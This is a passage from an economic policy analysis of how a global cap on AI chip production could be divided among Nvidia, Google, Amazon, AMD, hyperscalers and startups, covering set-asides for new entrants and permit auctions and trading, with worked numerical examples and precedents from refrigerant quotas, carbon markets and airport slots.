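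Google would need about nine percentage points more than its historical share to break even, and Amazon five. Nvidia could give up only six points before it lost money too.

Microsoft and Meta produce almost no chips of their own that could offset their losses as buyers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta for about 13 percent, and Amazon and Google for about 9 percent each. Most of AMD's accelerators also went to Meta and Microsoft. Combining these purchases with each company's own chips suggests that Microsoft owns about 17 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Meta and Amazon about 11 percent each. Google owns about 25 percent. With roughly 5 percent for Oracle, the five companies' shares add up to 69 percent, close to the 71 percent that Epoch AI reports for them.

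If Microsoft used 17 of the 100 units in the example and Meta used 11, the cap would cost Microsoft 243 and Meta 157. To make up for this, Microsoft would need 8 percent of the cap and Meta 5 percent, if they could make chips as cheaply as Google. Adding these to the break-even shares of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD raises the total from 104 to 117 percent.

Microsoft could pass some of its loss on to its cloud customers. Meta would bear nearly all of its own loss because it is the only one of the four that isn't a major cloud company.

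### Three rules compared

The table applies each rule to the worked example. The second rule counts a chip twice if its designer uses it. The third limits every designer to half the cap and divides the excess among the others in proportion to their past output. Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips count as zero because their past output is small and poorly known.

| | Break-even share | Past output | Computing power owned | Own chips count double | Ceiling of 50% |
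|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 65% | 0% | 51% | 50% |
| Google | 31% | 22% | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Microsoft | 8% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| Others | – | 3% | 36% | 2% | 4% |

Dividing the cap by ownership would do little for Google, which would still lose 169. Microsoft would gain the most, as much as 259, because it now pays the market price for nearly all its chips and with a quota could have them made at cost. Google already makes most of its chips at cost, so the main effect would still be that it has fewer of them.

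Microsoft could collect that gain only if it had a good enough chip to make. Otherwise it would have to let Nvidia or AMD use its quota and bargain with them over the profit. Nvidia would have no quota of its own and would need its customers' permission to make AI chips, so it would probably oppose the cap outright.

Ownership is also harder to measure than production. Epoch AI has no breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power. It estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, and the owners of those chips could hardly claim quota for them. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as ownership. Oracle leases its data centres and spends most of its investment budget on the equipment inside them, so it would get a much smaller quota if regulators counted buildings instead of chips.

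Counting companies' own chips double would turn Google's loss into a gain of 115, but Amazon would still lose 64. If Amazon rented three-quarters of its chips to Anthropic and those didn't count as Amazon's own use, its share would fall back to about 5 percent.

The ceiling is the simplest of the three to administer because regulators would need only production records. With a 50 percent ceiling, Nvidia could make 35 units, and the other designers together could still make 35. The whole cut in world output would therefore come from Nvidia, which would lose 300, or 15 percent of its profit. Google would gain 20 and AMD 86, while Amazon would lose 85. Microsoft and Meta would get nothing from the ceiling unless they already had chips in production.

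### The chip programmes in late 2026

These programmes are changing so quickly that a rule based on 2025 data would treat some of them badly. Google's is the largest. Duprey (2026), in *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027*, reports a 2027 forecast somewhat above the 8 million chips implied by DIGITIMES. Google has also shortened the time between new designs. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, announced two in November, bringing the year's total to four new TPU systems.

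Amazon's chip business, which also includes server processors, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year by the summer, according to Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, in addition to the chips it rents to Anthropic. It will start shipping Trainium systems to customers' own data centres in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates a price of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3, compared with about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. Amazon expects getting enough supply from TSMC to be its main difficulty.

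Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran AI services at scale, and design changes requested by OpenAI delayed the second, Maia 200, by about six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Maia 200 has been running OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Copilot since early 2026. From 2027 Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of Maia chips and make them the main hardware for running AI in its own products, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). A quota based on past output would block this expansion.

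Meta uses its MTIA chips to run AI on Facebook and Instagram. It planned to start making a new version, Iris, in September 2026 and expects its total computing capacity to reach 14 gigawatts in 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts*). Iris will supplement the Nvidia and AMD chips that Meta buys, so Meta will remain a large buyer.

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, only runs models that have already been trained. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to go from the first design to one ready for manufacture, and planned to have the chip in data centres by the end of 2026, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). Microsoft is among the companies that will house it, and Oracle also plans to install it, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026). If the companies housing the chips own them, dividing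 the cap by ownership would credit Jalapeño to Microsoft and Oracle, and OpenAI would get no quota for a chip it designed.

### How outside sales change Google's position

Google is becoming a merchant designer, a company that sells the chips it designs to others. Its parent company, Alphabet, says that nearly 100 customers want its TPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). Meta already runs AI services on them, as Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October. Google sells TPUs through Oracle and CruxAI, a company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, and expects to add more distributors, according to 财联社's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026).

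Anthropic is the largest known customer. Its filing for a share sale, as summarised by Parekh, lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion in commitments to Google Cloud, though not all of the Google Cloud amount is for TPUs. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Together these come to roughly $400 billion, about half of everything it has committed to spend on computing.

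These sales put Google in direct competition with Nvidia and make a cap less harmful to Google. Suppose customers took over 10 of the 25 units that Google uses in the example and paid the higher price for them. Google's break-even share would fall from 31 to 26 percent. If Google sold or rented out all its chips, its break-even share would be 19 percent. At its historical share of 22 percent, it would then gain 99 from the cap instead of losing 258.

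Google would not get the higher price on every chip at once. If Anthropic's leases fix the price for five years, Anthropic will keep much of the benefit of a shortage until the leases expire. But over time Google's view of a cap should move closer to Nvidia's, and Amazon's could follow once it starts selling Trainium.

A rule that favoured chips used in-house would discourage these sales. If regulators counted chips used in-house double and updated the count every year, each unit Google sold to an outsider would reduce its quota the next year by 0.36 units, worth about 15. Google would have to charge a customer about 27 percent more than the market price to make up for the loss. A fixed base period would avoid the problem.

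### Dependence on competitors

Giving cloud companies more quota could leave AI developers dependent on their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Google's Gemini models compete with theirs, and *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon has just released a large model called Ergo. The five largest owners of AI computing power have already increased their share of the world's total from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

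Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might use such a position against its competitors. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a rival loses money first and can only hope to recover it later. If it instead makes the rival's supplies more expensive, it may profit immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because the rival has to charge more or sell less. In their model, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the company can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the company's own average cost.

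In the worked example, Google could raise its rivals' costs at very little cost to itself. With its break-even quota of 21.5 units, it would use 17.5 and sell four. If it kept those four, it would give up 229 in sales and get computing power worth 207 to it, a net cost of about 23 (the figures are rounded). Everyone else would have four fewer units, and the price they paid would rise from 57.1 to 61.9. Keeping the chips would be profitable if Google's AI products gained more than 23 in profit from their rivals' higher costs.

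Without a cap, Nvidia could make four more units and the price would fall back, but under a cap no other designer could replace the units Google withheld. The objection is therefore stronger than it would be in an ordinary market, although it still depends on Google choosing to withhold chips.

Google has good reasons to keep selling to Anthropic, which has promised to pay it a great deal. Small AI developers without long contracts are more exposed, as are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mostly made by Nvidia. Companies outside the five largest buyers receive about 45 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, or about 29 of its 65 units in the example. Under a 50 percent ceiling, they would receive about 16 if Nvidia divided its sales as before. They would have to get any more chips from AMD or from the cloud companies they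 compete with.

Supporters of larger quotas for cloud companies can reply that AI developers already depend on Nvidia. Nvidia isn't neutral among them either. Parekh reports that it has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre that will use only Nvidia chips. After OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, it signed a new deal with Nvidia and said it had no plans to use TPUs. It has since reversed that position.

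Customers can still leave Nvidia, and some have begun to. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November that smaller rivals were winning customers even before Jensen Huang resigned. A cap that froze every designer's share would take away much of this choice.

For an AI developer, depending on Google or Amazon still seems riskier than depending on Nvidia, unless governments require Google and Amazon to supply outsiders. Nvidia develops some AI models, but it makes its money by selling chips, and Epoch AI knows of no large data centres that Nvidia runs for itself. It has good reason to charge AI developers as much as it can, but little reason to put them out of business. Google could gain from an AI developer's failure as well as from its business.

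### Requiring cloud companies to supply others

A government could give Google a larger quota on the condition that it sold or rented part of its output to companies it didn't control. In the example, Google would have to supply outsiders with four of its 21.5 units, a little under a fifth. The condition would place no burden on Google if it already planned to sell that many.

The price would be harder to regulate than the quantity. If Google only had to offer chips to outsiders, it could comply by asking for more than anyone would pay. Regulators could require it to charge outsiders the same price it charged its own AI teams, but a company can set its internal prices however it likes. Amazon would be easier to check than most, because its chip unit has kept separate accounts from its cloud business since a reorganisation in December 2025, according to Xie and colleagues. Auctioning the reserved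 chips would avoid the need to regulate the price, provided that Google's own teams couldn't bid.

Regulators would also have to make sure outsiders got current chips. A TPU is worth much less to a competitor if it arrives a year after Google's own teams get theirs. The condition could require Google to reserve the same fraction of every new TPU model for outsiders from its first month of production.

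The United States tried a similar approach with telephone networks. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices, and the companies fought over those prices in court for years. Chips would be easier in one way, because a buyer can run a chip without further help from the seller. Selling chips would protect AI developers better than renting them out, because a cloud company could refuse to renew a rental.

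### Google or Broadcom

Broadcom doesn't compete with Anthropic or OpenAI in AI models, which might make it a safer holder of the TPU quota than Google, but it could keep the scarcity rent. If it charged Google the full market price of 57.1 for every TPU, Google would lose 907 in the example, more than three times its loss at the historical share.

Giving the quota to Google would let it choose between design partners and keep their prices down. Google already works with MediaTek, and *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) reports an agreement to design chips with Marvell. If Broadcom held the quota, MediaTek and Marvell would need permission from Broadcom, their largest competitor, to make TPUs.

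Google therefore seems the better holder of the quota, with a duty to supply outsiders. Anthropic's leases need to be handled separately because Anthropic gets the leased systems through Broadcom, and Google could cut off the supply by giving Broadcom no quota. Regulators could set aside enough of Google's quota to fulfil leases signed before the negotiations began. The reasons for choosing Google also apply to OpenAI, which should hold the quota for its Jalapeño chips even though Broadcom orders them and other companies will house them.

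## Reserved shares for AMD and new chip designers

A startup that has never shipped a chip would get nothing under any of the rules described so far. It has no past output and owns few accelerators, and a ceiling on Nvidia would help only designers that already make chips. AMD's quota would be based on much smaller sales than it now expects. Governments could help both with a set-aside, a part of the cap reserved for a named group.

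### AMD's position in late 2026

AMD expects its accelerator revenue to overtake its server processor revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网. Accelerators must therefore have made up less than half of its $8.5 billion data-centre revenue in the third quarter, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was more than 25 times AMD's accelerator revenue.

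Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all use Helios, a complete rack of AMD accelerators and processors, according to *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026). AMD has also committed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic and has put $1 billion into Meta shares.

AMD's customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027, Kovar reports. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called an estimate of roughly $30 billion for the company's 2027 accelerator revenue "probably too low", according to DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue*.

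Wccftech's *AMD’s Server CPU Revenue Set To Surge 80% This Year* gives a forecast of close to a million AMD accelerators in 2026 and 1.9 million in 2027. Analysts expected only about 258,000 of the 2026 chips to come from the new MI400 series (Negi, 2026), so most would be older models. If governments froze total chip output at the 2026 level and kept each company's share the same, AMD would make 47 percent fewer chips in 2027 than forecast.

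Similarly, if AMD in the worked example expected to sell 10 of the 100 units but got a quota of 3.5 based on its old share, it would earn 137 instead of 220.

AMD's role as a supplier is a better argument for special treatment than its fast growth. A small cloud company that wants an alternative to Nvidia can buy from AMD without depending on Google or Amazon, which compete with it for customers. Fast growth alone doesn't justify special treatment, because forecasters expect Google to grow even faster.

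### The startups

Cerebras, which makes processors almost as large as a wafer, is now a public company. Its adjusted revenue was $230.9 million in the third quarter, up 70 percent from a year earlier (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026). It expects $940 million to $960 million for 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*, 2026), which is less than Nvidia's data-centre business takes in each day.

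Cerebras also has $26 billion of unfilled orders, a large part of them from OpenAI. It would need about 27 years to fill them at its 2026 rate of revenue. A quota based on past output would hold Cerebras to a small fraction of what its customers have already ordered.

Etched, founded in 2022, shipped its first rack in July 2026 to Jane Street, a trading firm that is also an investor. It has more than $1 billion in customer contracts and a valuation of $21 billion, according to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Etched's investors also include VentureTech Alliance, a fund linked to TSMC.

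Other startups are at different stages. MatX, founded by former Google engineers, raised $500 million in February 2026 and planned to ship its first chips in 2027. Tenstorrent, which raised almost $700 million in December 2024, already sells chips and licenses its designs. d-Matrix had raised $450 million by November 2025 for chips that run trained AI models.

Groq shows how a startup can stop being an independent competitor without a merger. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a $17 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal.

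*The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains why it is hard for the department to show that the deal was really a merger. Groq still exists as a company, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control of it. AMD, meanwhile, is buying another startup, Taalas, outright.

### How many chips a startup needs

A startup has to pay most of its development costs before it sells anything. Its quota must be large enough to recover them before the chip becomes outdated:

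smallest useful quota per year = development cost ÷ (profit per chip × years on sale)

The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a complex three-nanometre chip costs about $590 million, including software and testing but not the cost of building a company around the chip. Etched had raised $1.9 billion by August 2026, according to 财联社's *AI芯片初创公司Etched估值达210亿美元 量化交易巨头Jane Street成首个客户* (2026). Part of that money will pay for production, so the cost of reaching a first product probably lies between the two figures.

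Suppose governments capped world output at 30 million H100-equivalents a year and reserved 5 percent, or 1.5 million, for ten startups. With equal shares, each startup could make 150,000 H100-equivalents. If each of its chips had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, about the same as Nvidia's B200, it could make 60,000 chips a year.

Suppose also that each chip cost $10,000 to make and sold for $20,000, half the price of an Nvidia chip with the same computing power. Over two years, a startup would sell 120,000 chips and earn a gross profit of $1.2 billion. That would cover the $590 million design cost, but it is less than Etched has raised.

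A cap would raise chip prices, which would help. If the startup's price rose by 43 percent, as in the worked example, its profit per chip would rise from $10,000 to $18,600. The table shows how many startups the reserve could then support, with two years of sales for each chip:

| Development cost | Profit per chip | Chips needed per year | Share of the cap | Startups a 5% reserve could support |
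|---|---|---|---|---|
| $590 million | $10,000 | 29,500 | 0.25% | 20 |
| $590 million | $18,600 | 15,900 | 0.13% | 37 |
| $1.9 billion | $10,000 | 95,000 | 0.79% | 6 |
| $1.9 billion | $18,600 | 51,100 | 0.43% | 11 |

The ten-way split works in three of the four cases. It fails if development is expensive and buyers don't pay more for the startup's chips. The prices here are invented, and a startup that couldn't sell its whole quota would need a larger profit on each chip.

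Even a startup that recovered its costs would be far below minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which the average cost per chip is close to its lowest. Spread over 120,000 chips, a development cost of $1.9 billion comes to about $15,800 a chip. Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, are only about 8 percent of its revenue. A startup would need to grow well beyond its first quota to compete with Nvidia on cost.

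Governments would therefore do better to reserve larger quotas for fewer startups. Six quotas of about 0.8 percent would be safer than ten of 0.5 percent, though regulators would have to turn away more applicants.

### Who would give up the reserved share

If a 5 percent reserve reduced every designer's historical share proportionally, Nvidia's share in the worked example would fall from 65 to 61.8 percent. Nvidia would still gain from the cap, but its gain would fall from 195 to 88. Google's loss would grow from 258 to 290, and AMD's gain would shrink from 27 to 20.

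AMD shouldn't share a reserve with startups, because it could easily use the whole reserve itself. Governments could instead reserve 5 percent of the cap for startups and raise AMD's own quota to 8 percent, which is its break-even share if it expects to sell 10 units. That would leave 87 percent for everyone else. Nvidia would get 59.5 percent of the cap, just above its break-even share of 59 percent, and Google would lose 313.

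Helping both groups would therefore take almost everything Nvidia could give up without losing money, and leave nothing to compensate Google. Nvidia might still accept this if it expected to lose some customers to AMD anyway.

### Reserves for refrigerants and carbon permits

The United States used a small reserve when it began to limit HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 cuts HFC production and imports by 85 percent by 2036. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to meet the full needs of six uses that Congress had singled out, including making computer chips. It then gave existing companies allowances for 2022 and 2023 based on the average of their three highest years between 2011 and 2019.

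The EPA reserved allowances worth 7.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for newcomers and for small importers missing from its earlier data. That was 2.7 percent of the consumption allowances for 2022, which companies need to import HFCs. A newcomer could get at most 200,000 tonnes' worth, enough to import about 96 tonnes of R-410A, a common refrigerant. That amount would fill some 30,000 home air conditioners at three kilograms each.

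An importer can run a business on that scale because it can buy the gas from an existing factory. The reserve brought in small importers but no new American HFC manufacturer. It is too recent to show how many of the importers will last, and it offers little evidence on whether a similar reserve could support a chip company that has to spend $590 million on a design.

The EPA moved these newcomers into the main pool in 2024 and didn't open another reserve. Their allowances shrank with everyone else's as the national limit fell from 90 to 60 percent of its starting level. A new entrant now has to buy allowances from an existing holder, and each sale cancels an extra 5 percent of the amount sold. The importer IGas challenged the EPA's decision to leave 2020 out of the base period, but lost in court in 2025.

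The European Union's carbon market had a larger reserve, setting aside 5 percent of all permits for new entrants from 2013 to 2020. 300 million of these permits went to fund clean energy projects, and companies claimed less than half of the remaining 480 million or so.

A "new entrant" meant a new factory or a large expansion of an old one, so existing companies could use the reserve too. The reserve mostly helped companies build capacity, so it gives little evidence about new competitors. Newcomers also didn't depend on it, because they could buy permits on the open market. The economist Denny Ellerman argued in *New Entrant and Closure Provisions* (2008) that free permits for new plants encouraged companies to build too much capacity.

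A chip reserve open to any new product could have the same problem. Nvidia releases new chips every year and could claim part of the reserve for each of them. The reserve should be limited to companies that are new or small, whatever the age of their designs.

### Airport slots

Airports are a closer comparison, because at a full airport an airline can't add a flight without a slot, which is permission to take off or land at a certain time. In 1986 the US government took back about 5 percent of the slots at four crowded airports and gave them by lottery to new airlines and airlines with few slots. That year it also began letting airlines buy and sell slots.

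Few of the newcomers lasted. The US General Accounting Office found that American and United increased their share of domestic slots at Chicago's O'Hare airport from 66 percent in 1986 to 87 percent in 1996. Airlines founded after air travel was deregulated in 1978 held about 1 percent. Some newcomers had sold their slots, and others had failed or merged.

The European Union has offered new airlines first choice of half the slots in each airport's pool since 1993. But the pool contains only new slots and those that other airlines have returned. An airline can keep a slot by using it at least 80 percent of the time, so few slots reach the pool at a full airport such as Heathrow. For most of that period, an airline also lost its priority once it had five slots a day, enough for only two return flights.

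The European Commission proposed a broader definition in 2011, partly because the old one left slots spread among airlines too small to compete. The proposal never became law.

Larger reserves have had mixed results. When the owner of British Airways bought its rival BMI in 2012, EU regulators made it offer 12 daily pairs of Heathrow slots to competitors. Virgin Atlantic used them to start a domestic service in 2013 but closed it in 2015. Flybe began using some of the slots in 2017 and collapsed in 2020.

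JetBlue did much better. The US government gave it up to 75 daily slots at New York's Kennedy airport in 1999, before its first flight, and it grew into one of the airport's largest airlines. JetBlue had more money than most new airlines, so the slots don't explain all of its success. Still, the contrast with the 1986 lottery supports giving a few newcomers a large enough share each to build a business.

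### Rules for a chip reserve

The first rule would have to define a newcomer. Regulators could admit a company only if it made less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power and didn't belong to one of the largest chip designers or cloud companies. The second condition is needed because Microsoft and Meta have made few powerful chips and could otherwise use the whole reserve themselves. Age would be a poor test because Cerebras and Tenstorrent are about ten years old but still small.

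They would also have to decide how much of a startup a larger company could own. The EPA excluded newcomers that shared owners or family ties with existing allowance holders, to stop those holders from setting up new companies to get more allowances. A strict rule could hurt chip startups, which often raise money from customers. Cerebras, for example, gives its large customers warrants (rights to buy its shares). A limit on voting control would suit this industry better than a ban on investment.

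The chip startup Etched took almost three years from its first funding to a finished design, and investors in a company like it would want to know in advance that it would be allowed to make the chip. Regulators could promise a startup a quota several years ahead and set deadlines for finishing the design, showing a working test chip and placing an order with a foundry. A startup that missed a deadline would lose its quota for that year but could apply again.

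An ordinary use-it-or-lose-it rule would release unused quota too late for others to use it. If a startup gave up its quota in December, TSMC couldn't make another designer's chips before the year ended. Startups should have to confirm their orders at least six months before their quota expires, so that regulators can offer any unused part to others. Regulators should also allow for delays at the foundry, or a startup could lose its quota because TSMC had put a larger customer first.

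The reserve would need a limit on resale, because many startups could make more money by selling their quotas than by selling chips. In the example, a startup with a quota of 60,000 chips would earn about $1.1 billion a year from its own chips after the price rise. Nvidia could earn $2.8 billion from the same quota. If Nvidia paid the startup $2 billion for it, both would be better off, but the reserved quota would be used to make more Nvidia chips.

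A ban on reselling quota wouldn't be enough. Nvidia could license a startup's technology and hire its engineers, as in the Groq deal, while the startup remained the legal owner of the quota. Regulators should take back the quota whenever a large designer gains control of a startup's products, even if it doesn't buy the company. Ordinary licences and foundry partnerships could remain legal.

This rule would make startups less valuable to buyers, which might discourage some investors. Investors could still sell a startup for its technology and engineers, as Taalas's owners are doing, or license its technology to a larger designer, as Groq did.

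A successful startup would eventually have to leave the reserve. If it lost all its reserved quota on reaching 1 percent of world output, it would do better to stop growing at 0.9 percent. A regulator could avoid this by letting the company keep its existing quota when it moves into the main pool, where the ordinary rules would apply.

Regulators would then have to refill the reserve. They could shrink every quota in the main pool by 1 percent a year, which would free almost one percentage point of the cap annually. If Nvidia started with 61.8 percent, it would fall below its break-even share in the fifth year, or in the third if quotas shrank by 2 percent a year. A slower rate would be easier for Nvidia to accept but would let in fewer new companies.

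### Weaker chips or a frozen market

A reserve would give some of the world's limited output to chips that buyers value less. In the example, buyers pay half as much for a startup's chip as for an Nvidia chip with the same computing power. Moving 5 percent of output to such chips would lower the total value of that year's accelerators by about 2.5 percent. Buyers would also have to adapt their software to several new designs.

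The argument for the reserve is that a market with fixed shares would lose a source of better designs. Nvidia had far more engineers and money than Groq but still paid $17 billion to use Groq's technology. If a startup's idea made every other accelerator 3 percent more valuable, the gain would exceed the yearly cost of the reserve. Investors won't pay to develop such ideas if the startup can never sell its chips.

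Existing designers would still improve their products under a cap, because they could charge more for chips with better memory or software. The reserve matters most for ideas that existing designers would rather not pursue because they would have to abandon products or software that already sell well.

Most of the startups described here concentrate on inference, the running of finished AI models, but they have also yet to win much of that market. Nvidia is extending its dominance there, according to Chen (2026) in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*. Many reserved quotas could go to companies that fail, as Flybe did with its slots at Heathrow.

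A small reserve still seems worthwhile if the cap is likely to last. If the cap lasted only two years, the reserve would end before a startup that had just begun designing a chip could use it, and would mainly help companies such as Cerebras and Etched that already have one. Over ten years, several generations of startups could use it, and the loss from shutting them out would be much larger.

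## Auctioning and reselling shares

Governments dividing a cap would have to decide whether to give quota away or sell it, which mostly affects who keeps the profit, and whether designers could trade it afterwards, which mostly affects who makes the chips. These choices can be combined in any way. In the American sulphur dioxide market, power companies received nearly all their permits free and could trade them, while the government auctioned less than 3 percent a year (Montero 2009, *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*).

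### When the first division doesn't affect production

Suppose governments gave AMD the whole cap of 70 units in the worked example, where a chip sells for 57.1. AMD would earn 39.1 on each unit it made, while Nvidia, with its lower costs, would earn 47.1. If AMD sold Nvidia a permit to make one unit for 43, both would be better off. Selling all its permits this way would leave AMD with most of the profit from chips that Nvidia made.

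The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain at no cost, a right goes to whoever values it most, regardless of who had it first. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved a version of this for pollution licences. In a competitive market, companies trade licences until they have cut pollution at the lowest total cost, and the initial division of licences affects only how rich each company is. This result is harder to achieve when pollution does more harm in some places than in others, but a worldwide cap would count a chip the same wherever it was made.

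Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins, in a 2011 review of permit markets, used the term "independence property" to mean that the final distribution of permits after trading does not depend on who received them first. The most important of its several conditions is that no company can influence the permit price. The chip market does not meet this condition because Nvidia makes about 65 percent of the world's AI computing power.

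Trading also has to be easy. There are few designers and every permit would be the same, so finding a trading partner would be simple. But TSMC plans its production long in advance, and a permit bought in October for the same year is useless to a designer that has no wafers on order. Designers could trade next year's permits much more easily than this year's.

A company's future quota must not depend on what it makes now. Basing quotas on output during a fixed past period meets this condition. If that period kept moving forward, AMD might refuse a good offer for its permits because selling them would reduce its output and therefore its later quotas.

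For resale to work well, holders also have to be willing to sell whenever a permit is worth more to someone else, and everyone has to trade under the same rules. But Google might not sell permits to Nvidia if the extra chips would go to OpenAI, and the United States would probably stop American designers from selling permits to Huawei.

Hahn and Stavins found support for the independence property in some permit markets but not all. One of the best tests comes from southern California's market for nitrogen oxides, where regulators had randomly assigned factories to two permit cycles. Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff used the random assignment to separate the effect of free permits from other differences between factories, and found no clear sign that factories with more free permits polluted more. A chip market would have perhaps a dozen participants, though, compared with hundreds in the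 California market.

### What each designer would bid

The most a designer would pay for a permit is the new chip price minus its cost of making the chip:

| Designer | Chip price | Cost | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 57.1 | 10 | 47.1 |
| Google | 57.1 | 15 | 42.1 |
| Amazon | 57.1 | 15 | 42.1 |
| AMD | 57.1 | 18 | 39.1 |
| Startup | 28.6 | 10 | 18.6 |

The startup's chip sells for half the usual price, as in the earlier example of a reserve for newcomers. In an open auction, Nvidia could outbid everyone for every permit. In this example, it would buy the whole cap for just over 42.1 a unit, the price at which Google and Amazon would drop out. In practice, some customers would pay more for a TPU or an AMD chip that suited their software, so Nvidia wouldn't win everything, but it could easily end up with more than its historical 65 percent.

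Nvidia's advantage over Google in bidding for permits depends on Broadcom's profit margin. TPUs cost slightly less to make than Nvidia chips with the same computing power, but Google pays Broadcom more than twice their manufacturing cost. If Broadcom accepted a smaller margin on the extra chips that more permits would allow, Google might match Nvidia's bids.

At 42.1 a unit, the auction would raise 2,950. That is much more than the scarcity rent of 1,200, because a designer would need a permit for every chip it made, including those it would have sold profitably without a cap. Designers competing for permits would therefore bid away most of their existing profits too. Nvidia would earn 5 on each of the 70 units, a total of 350, compared with 1,950 before the cap, so it would lose any reason it had to welcome higher chip prices.

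Permits for a cap of 30 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 million B200s, would cost about $500 billion a year at $42,100 per B200. That is more than Nvidia's revenue, which was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $463 billion at an annual rate. Designers would have to raise much of the permit money before they sold the chips, which would be hardest for AMD and startups. Governments would also have to agree on which of them received the money, since the designers are mostly American, the factories mostly Taiwanese and the buyers all over the world.

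### How Nvidia could influence the permit price

These bids assume that designers offer what a permit is worth to them. A large buyer can do better by bidding for fewer permits and letting the price fall. Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market with one large company and many small ones that take the price as given. In the form Montero uses, the large company trades until

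permit price − (permits it sells × fall in price for each extra permit sold) = value of one more permit to itself

Purchases count as negative sales. For a company that neither buys nor sells, the middle term is zero and the market works as it would under full competition.

Suppose each permit is worth 47 to Nvidia, while the first permit is worth 54 to its rivals and each further one is worth 0.35 less. If governments auctioned 70 permits and every company bid what the permits were worth to it, the rivals would buy 20, Nvidia would buy 50 and the price would be 47. Nvidia would make no profit on its permits. If Nvidia bid for only 25, the rivals would take 45, the price would fall to 38.25 and Nvidia would make a profit of 219. The government would lose about 600 in revenue, and rivals would use 25 permits that were worth more to Nvidia.

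If governments gave Nvidia 60 permits and its rivals 10, Nvidia would have 10 more than it would use in a competitive market. It would sell only five of them, to keep the price at 48.75. With 50 permits, it would have no reason to trade. Free quota can therefore reduce Nvidia's power over the permit price if it is close to what Nvidia would use in a competitive market. Regulators wouldn't know that amount exactly, but Nvidia's past output is a better guess than zero.

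Permits also affect competition in the chip market. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, pointed out that a large company might buy extra permits, or refuse to sell spare ones, to raise its rivals' costs. Under a chip cap, a large company could also leave permits unused to make all chips scarcer.

Whether this would pay depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. When rivals can't increase their output, a designer gains by leaving some of its own quota idle if

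its share of output > elasticity of demand × its profit margin

With an elasticity of 1, Nvidia's margin under the cap is 82 percent, and it would gain by holding back chips only if its share of output were above 82 percent. Its share is 65 percent, so it would make every chip it could. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price is 81.6, Nvidia's margin is 88 percent and the threshold falls to 44 percent. Nvidia could then buy a permit from Google for 66.6 and leave it unused. This would raise the price of each unit by 2.4, so Nvidia would earn 108.4 more on the 45.5 units it makes.

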